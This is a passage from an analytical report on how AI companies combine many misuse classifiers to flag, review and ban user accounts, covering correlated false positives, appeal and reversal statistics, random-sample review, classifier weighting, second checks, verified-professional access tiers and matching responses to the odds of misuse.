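With a correlation of 0.01, the count is 1.4 times the prediction at two firings, 3.7 times at three and 13 times at four. About 750 innocent accounts would have exactly five firings, but an engineer who checked only the accounts with two firings and applied the same factor of 1.4 would expect about 19. The company therefore has to check whether the excess grows with the number of firings.

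But misusers can also cause a growing excess, so it doesn't prove that the classifiers misfire together. Misusers cause all of the excess in the third column, where the count is 1.3 times the prediction at four firings, 14 times at five and about 1,700 times at six or more. This happens because they set off six classifiers on average and shuffling scatters their firings across other accounts. The company needs to remove misusers from the table before shuffling, or at least put an upper limit on how much of the excess they could explain.

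Forensic scientists disagreed about a similar problem. According to Brenner, Bruce Budowle of the FBI told a conference in 2006 that searching a database for partial matches was pointless because nobody knew which people in it were related. Brenner replied that the search was still informative, because critics of the DNA statistics would have a case if a reasonable estimate of the number of relatives could not explain the excess matches. He accepted that the test would not work for complete matches, because many offenders were in the national database twice, under different names or from different states. He recommended looking at near-complete matches instead.

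An AI company can use the same reasoning. In the last column, about 26,200 more accounts have three firings than shuffling predicts. If the company is confident it has no more than 1,000 misusers, at least 25,200 of the extra accounts must be innocent. Even if the limit were 10,000, most of the extra accounts would still be innocent.

This argument is weakest for the accounts the company is most likely to ban. There are 1,630 accounts with five or more firings, so if there are at most 1,000 misusers, at least 630 of these accounts are innocent. If the company thought it might have 2,000 misusers, the count could not show that any of these accounts were innocent, and someone would have to read them. The company could then remove the confirmed misusers from the data and shuffle the remaining accounts again.

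Shuffling can also help explain the overlap. If the company shuffles firings only among customers who send similar numbers of messages and the excess disappears, heavy use is the likely cause. The company can do all of this without anyone reading a conversation, and it could publish the table without identifying any customer.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

The most detailed public figures on mistaken bans come from appeals. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, nearly eight times the number it had reported for the previous six months.

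| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Either 10.6% or 0.37% can be read as Anthropic's error rate only under certain assumptions. The share of bans that were wrong would be 10.6% if people who appealed were typical of everyone banned and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly. About 1.2 million bans would then have been mistakes. The share would be 0.37%, or 42,000 mistakes, if every wrongly banned customer appealed and won.

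Both assumptions are implausible. Someone who has lost an account they use for work has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer may open another one. But many innocent people may not appeal either, especially if they used the service only occasionally. Suppose Anthropic wrongly banned 84,000 people, half of them appealed and all of those won. Or suppose it wrongly banned 840,000 people, a tenth of them appealed and half of those won. Both cases give 42,000 reversals, and the rest of the 398,000 appeals could have come from people who had broken the rules. But 0.7% of bans would be wrong in the first case and 7.4% in the second.

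Even the correct share would not be the false-flag rate of a k-of-n rule, because it would be a share of bans, not of innocent accounts. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it does not say how many bans had each cause. Many of the 11.4 million bans may not have involved counting signals, and no published source shows how many did.

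The reversal rate tripled between the two half-years, while the share of banned customers who appealed barely changed. Anthropic might have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell which of these happened.

Other companies' figures don't provide a useful standard either. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which analyses European reports for the second half of 2025, calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate", but the rates it gives range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. This gap probably depends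 more on what the companies remove and who complains than on how accurate their classifiers are. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, so some users appeal without a real case.

An appeal can reverse a ban without showing that the ban was a mistake. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* describes an independent body in Dublin that received more than 14,000 requests in a year to review account bans and restrictions. Platforms supplied enough evidence for it to assess the suspension in fewer than 150 cases. It issued more than 7,000 default decisions in users' favour because platforms had not supplied the evidence.

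The number of suspensions can be misleading too. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The rate of successful appeals per reported suspension is therefore hard to interpret.

### Reviewing a random sample of flags

A better way to find out how many flags are wrong is to have people review a random sample of them. If reviewers checked 1,000 random bans and found 50 mistakes, the true share would probably be between about 4% and 7%. If they found none, the rule of three would put it below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 34,000 mistakes among 11.4 million bans. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 83 hours. It would reveal more about the error rate than the 398,000 appeals do, because the company would choose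 the accounts at random instead of relying on which customers complain.

The same review can measure the false-flag rate. With a correlation of 0.01, the 5-of-20 rule flags 1,630 accounts in the invented service. If reviewers checked 200 of these, they would find about 106 innocent ones, which suggests that roughly 53% of the flagged accounts, or about 860, are innocent. Nearly all of the service's 10 million accounts are innocent, so the false-flag rate is about 1 in 11,500. The company would get this figure from about 17 hours of review, without assembling a large set of accounts known to be innocent.

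The company should draw the sample before it considers appeals and include only flags from the rule it wants to measure. It would also learn more by sampling separately for each number of firings, since flags on accounts that barely reach the threshold are the least reliable.

Reviewers can make mistakes as well. They may be unable to tell a penetration tester from an attacker by reading the conversations, and they may expect guilt if they know every account was flagged. A company could have two people judge each account separately, or ask some customers for proof that their work was authorised. It should also report how many cases remained unclear, since counting them all as misuse would make the rule look better than it is.

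### Accounts just below the threshold

A review of flagged accounts cannot find the misusers that the rule missed. To estimate how many of them fell just below the threshold, and to judge whether lowering it would be worthwhile, the company has to review accounts that were one firing short.

In the invented service, that means accounts with exactly four firings. If misfires are independent, there are 543 such accounts, 130 of which belong to misusers, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 48 misusers. If misfires have a correlation of 0.01, there are 5,450 such accounts, still including 130 misusers, and the sample would contain only about five. The company could therefore tell from the sample whether lowering the threshold to four would add about 400 false flags or about 5,300.

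The drawback is that people read private conversations from accounts that the company's own rule did not flag. About 152 of the 200 people in the sample would be innocent in the independent case, and about 195 in the correlated one. Reviewing flagged accounts also exposes innocent customers, but the company can justify it as a check before a ban. Reviewing accounts below the threshold is mainly a way to improve the rule, so the case for keeping samples small and removing names before anyone reads the conversations is stronger.

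Apple's plan made this kind of review impossible because it hid all matches below the threshold. Customers' devices would even have replaced some of the records attached to photos with fake ones to disguise the number of matches. This protected people with a few false matches, but it also prevented Apple from counting how many accounts had one, two or three. Apple said it might change the threshold as it learned more about NeuralHash's errors, but it would have had to learn about them from test collections and from accounts that had already passed the threshold.

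## Rules that do better than a plain count

A plain count gives every classifier that fires the same weight, even though some are more accurate, similar ones repeat each other's mistakes, and some innocent people set off many of them. A company that has measured these problems can adjust its rule for each. Weighting the classifiers and merging similar ones help, but the largest gains come from adding evidence that goes wrong for different reasons than the original classifiers. The company can also respond more mildly when it is less sure.

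### Weighting each classifier

Suppose two classifiers each fire on 30% of misusers, but the precise one fires on 0.1% of innocent accounts and the noisy one on 1.9%. Their average false-positive rate is still 1%. In the invented service, the precise classifier would flag 210 misusers and about 9,800 innocent accounts that the noisy one does not. The noisy classifier would flag another 210 misusers and about 189,800 innocent accounts that the precise one does not. A count gives all these accounts one point, although the odds of misuse are about 19 times higher for those flagged only by the precise classifier.

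A better score adds up the logarithms of the classifiers' likelihood ratios. A classifier that fires adds log(q/p), and one that doesn't fire adds log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is slightly negative. With base-10 logarithms, each point multiplies the odds of misuse by ten. Because the odds start at 9,999 to 1 against misuse, an account needs a score of about 4 for misuse to be as likely as not.

| Classifier | Points if it fires | Points if it stays silent |
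| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise (fires on 0.1% of innocent accounts) | +2.48 | −0.15 |
| Noisy (fires on 1.9% of innocent accounts) | +1.20 | −0.15 |

If ten of the 20 classifiers are precise and ten are noisy, all independent, a 5-of-20 count catches 762 misusers and produces about nine false flags. A rule that gives more points for firings from precise classifiers, and flags accounts with at least four points, catches 860 misusers and produces about ten false flags. Three firings from precise classifiers are enough to flag an account under this rule, but an account with firings only from noisy classifiers needs six.

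Weighting requires the company to know both error rates of every classifier and keep them up to date. It also gains little when the classifiers are about equally good. When Kohli weighted nine AI models by accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. It would have been about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. Weighting helped little because the models had similar error rates, and it didn't remove the overlap in their errors.

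### Why the weights overstate the evidence

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, so it assumes independence. In the standard version of the service, each firing has a likelihood ratio of 30, so under that assumption two firings multiply the odds of misuse by 900. If false firings have a correlation of 0.05, the two classifiers fire together on 0.0595% of innocent accounts and 9% of misusers, and the correct multiplier is about 151. If the second classifier is a copy of the first, the correct multiplier is 30.

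*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to the wrong answer with near certainty, even when each judge's error rates are correct. The paper proposes a model that also describes how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. If that tendency is the same for both possible answers, the best rule is still a weighted sum, with the weights corrected for overlap. If it differs, the rule must also score pairs of votes. The method beat the standard ones in tests with six AI models on three tasks, including judging whether text was toxic. Kohli tested a simpler correction for correlation, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

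Misuse classifiers probably need the version that scores pairs, because innocent security testers and criminals are unlikely to set off the same combinations equally often. With twenty classifiers, there are 190 pairs to score. The company has millions of innocent accounts to learn from, but even if it had identified all 1,000 misusers, a typical pair would have fired together on only about 90 of them.

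If the classifiers are equally good, correlation may not call for weights. According to *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009), a count is then almost the best possible rule as long as detection rates are far above false-alarm rates, but the right threshold depends on the correlation. Adjusting the threshold is not always enough, since in the earlier calculations with a correlation of 0.05, no threshold gave mostly correct flags unless the classifiers' firings on misusers were correlated too.

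### One vote per family

A simpler remedy for overlap is to let similar classifiers share one vote. Suppose 12 of the 20 classifiers are prompts to the same model and always fire together, while the other eight are independent. Under a 5-of-20 rule, one mistake by the shared model is enough to flag an account. If the 12 share a vote, that mistake adds only one vote out of nine.

| Rule | Misusers caught | False flags |
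| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 20 firings | 341 | 99,990 |
| 14 of 20 firings | 223 | 269 |
| 4 of 9 votes | 270 | 12 |

Raising the plain count's threshold to 14 removes most of the false flags, but an account can then be flagged only if the shared model fires. The nine-vote rule catches more misusers with far fewer false flags because it can also flag accounts that the shared model missed.

Real families are less uniform, so merging their members discards some evidence. The company also has to decide when a family counts as firing. If one member firing is enough and the 12 members are independent, the family fires on 11.4% of innocent accounts instead of 1%. Setting a threshold for the family as a whole avoids this.

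A company should group classifiers by how often they misfire on the same innocent accounts, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to which ones do. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of seven suppliers, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The company should also group repeated firings from the same classifier. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* warns that several reports from one sensor are repeated decisions, not additional sensors.

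Merging does nothing for a penetration tester whose work sets off truly different families.

### A second check

Another option is to keep the count and run a second check on the accounts it flags. With a correlation of 0.05, the 5-of-20 rule flags 762 misusers and about 24,900 innocent accounts. Suppose the second check still flags 90% of those misusers. The next table compares a check that still flags only 1% of the innocent accounts with one that shares the classifiers' errors and still flags 30%. The last row assumes that a person then spends five minutes on each remaining account.

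| | No second check | Check passes 1% of the innocent | Check passes 30% of the innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers left | 762 | 686 | 686 |
| Innocent accounts left | 24,900 | 249 | 7,470 |
| Precision | 3.0% | 73% | 8.4% |
| Hours of human review | 2,140 | 78 | 680 |

Both checks make the company miss the same 76 misusers. For most of the remaining flags to be correct, the check must keep flags on no more than about 2.8% of the innocent accounts that reach it. Its false-positive rate on these accounts can be much higher than on ordinary customers, because five classifiers have already wrongly flagged them. The company would therefore learn little about how well the check works by testing it on a random sample of customers.

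A third check of the same type may not help either, since the 7,470 remaining accounts are those the second check misjudged. A different source of information, such as a signed contract for a penetration test, is more promising than another reading of the same conversations.

OpenAI uses an automated second check for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. A single request can trigger it. A high volume of recent requests that look risky can also trigger it, and the checks may then temporarily run on everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks does not mean it has found a violation. They can wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. A mistake at this stage usually just delays an innocent user, which is much less harmful than a ban. But new activity that looks risky can extend the period of extra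 checks, so someone whose ordinary work keeps triggering the system may face delays indefinitely.

### Reading the whole account

Some misuse never sets off a classifier. In a click farm, for example, no single click is harmful, so the count of flags can stay at zero, and then no weighting or threshold can detect the fraud.

Sumers and colleagues designed Anthropic's hierarchical summarization partly for this problem. It works in two stages:

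1. A language model condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects in the real world.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check its conclusions.

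Anthropic used the method alongside ordinary classifiers to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. It instructed the model to flag the known harms on a list and anything else that was clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

Staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. At that accuracy rate, a report on 200 interactions would still draw on about eight summaries that were not accurate enough. The reports were harder to test. Reviewers who agreed that a report suggested a violation then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable and say they measured precision against the reviewers'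 judgments, but they give no figures. Because the reviewers followed up reports that looked suspicious, their checks also provide little evidence about misuse that a report had missed.

Reading the whole account should also help some innocent users. Thirty questions about poison look less suspicious when a reader sees that they all concern chapter 12 of a novel. But if the first stage gets the user's purpose wrong, it may repeat the mistake in every summary, and the second stage will find a consistent pattern. The method also requires software to read and summarise everything the user does. Anthropic limits access to the summaries as strictly as access to the conversations.

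### Separate rules for verified professionals

A company that knows which of its users are penetration testers can judge them by different standards from everyone else. OpenAI launched a programme to do this in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. At the time, OpenAI automatically diverted suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2, and customers could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

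Its current version has two main tiers. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, which requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who wants fewer refusals on Astra needs Daybreak Red, which is open only to organisations.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Cyber Verification Program. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming software flaws. Penetration testing and developing attack tools require a higher tier, which again is only for organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, supply evidence of recent work, and employ at least two testers with offensive security qualifications, which someone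 working alone could not do.

Individuals have fewer options in biology. OpenAI limits its specialised models to organisations with business agreements and approved laboratories at American universities, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. It concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

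Researchers who cannot get access have complained on OpenAI's forum. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reports that the system blocked a question about acidity in infected cells. The virologist pays for a personal account because the university has no institutional one. An American doctoral student in the same thread proposes checking individuals yearly, using their identity documents, transcripts, grants and publications. These posts don't show how common the problem is, and outsiders cannot check what the users asked, but the eligibility rules confirm that both faced an obstacle. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). This may help the student but not the virologist, because the plan covers only American universities.

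These exclusions also limit how much verification can raise precision. In the earlier example, 99,990 innocent users were prone to misfires, and the 5-of-20 rule flagged about 37,000 of them along with 762 misusers. If 80% of these innocent users verified themselves and moved to a separate rule, the 5-of-20 rule would still flag about 7,400 of the rest, and precision would rise only from 2% to about 9%. About 98% would have to verify themselves for most flags to be correct. A programme that leaves out freelancers and small laboratories is unlikely to reach that share.

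Verified users still need monitoring, because a criminal could steal a verified account or obtain one by fraud and would then face weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires verified users to let it retain their data for this monitoring, with some exceptions. A programme with looser entry rules would admit more innocent researchers and probably more impostors.

### Matching the response to the odds

A company does not have to treat every flag as grounds for a ban. Let P be the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, H the harm of acting against an innocent customer, and M the harm that acting against a misuser would prevent. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × H, and doing nothing has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is better when

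P / (1 − P) > H / M

The left side is the odds of misuse. If wrongly banning a customer does nine times as much harm as failing to ban a misuser, the company should ban only when the odds are better than 9 to 1, which means a probability above 90%.

The next table applies the rule to four responses, using invented harm ratios. The last column gives the exact number of firings that would justify each response in the original service, where classifiers err independently.

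| Response | H / M | Minimum probability of misuse | Firings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | 1/50 | 2% | 4 |
| Temporary suspension | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Ban | 9 | 90% | 5 |
| Police referral | 99 | 99% | 6 |

With a correlation of 0.05, an account with exactly five firings has about a 1.2% chance of belonging to a misuser, which is too low even for rerouting. If the account also passes the better of the two second checks, the probability rises to about 51%, just enough for a temporary suspension. If it passes the worse one, the probability is about 3.4%, which justifies only rerouting.

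M includes only the harm that a response would prevent, so even the risk of a pandemic doesn't by itself justify banning people on very slight evidence. If rerouting already keeps the dangerous answers from the user, a ban prevents little further harm and would hurt an innocent customer much more than rerouting would. The company should therefore compare each response with the next mildest one as well as with doing nothing. A ban is easier to justify when the misuser could get what they need from the weaker model, or when milder measures have already failed.

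Companies can also reduce H. Telling customers that they have been rerouted lets them object, and a quick, competent appeal makes a mistaken ban less damaging. Checking single requests instead of accounts keeps a mistaken flag from disrupting a customer's other work. OpenAI said in early 2026 that it planned to make this change in most cases.

A police referral needs a different probability, because the company may be certain that someone broke its rules and still have no reason to think they will hurt anybody. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, investigate a limited subset of cases more deeply, and notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The table's 99% threshold may be too strict when the risk is imminent, because someone could die during a delay. It is more sensible for reporting past conduct, because hearing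 a few days earlier helps the police little and an innocent person could face a search or an arrest.

### What reviewers have time for

Suppose the company has 100 hours for human review, enough for 1,200 accounts at five minutes each. If reviewers picked accounts at random from those the 5-of-20 rule flags at a correlation of 0.05, they would find about 36 misusers. If they picked from the accounts that remain after the weaker second check, they would find about 101. The better second check leaves 935 accounts, so they could review all of them in 78 hours and find the 686 misusers among them.

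When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, the company should start with the accounts where each minute of review would prevent the most expected harm. Expected harm depends on the severity of the suspected misuse as well as its probability, so a 5% chance of weapons development can come before a 50% chance of advertising spam. Accounts at the bottom of the queue may never get a review, and if the company bans them automatically instead, it is using its harshest response on the accounts it has the least information about.
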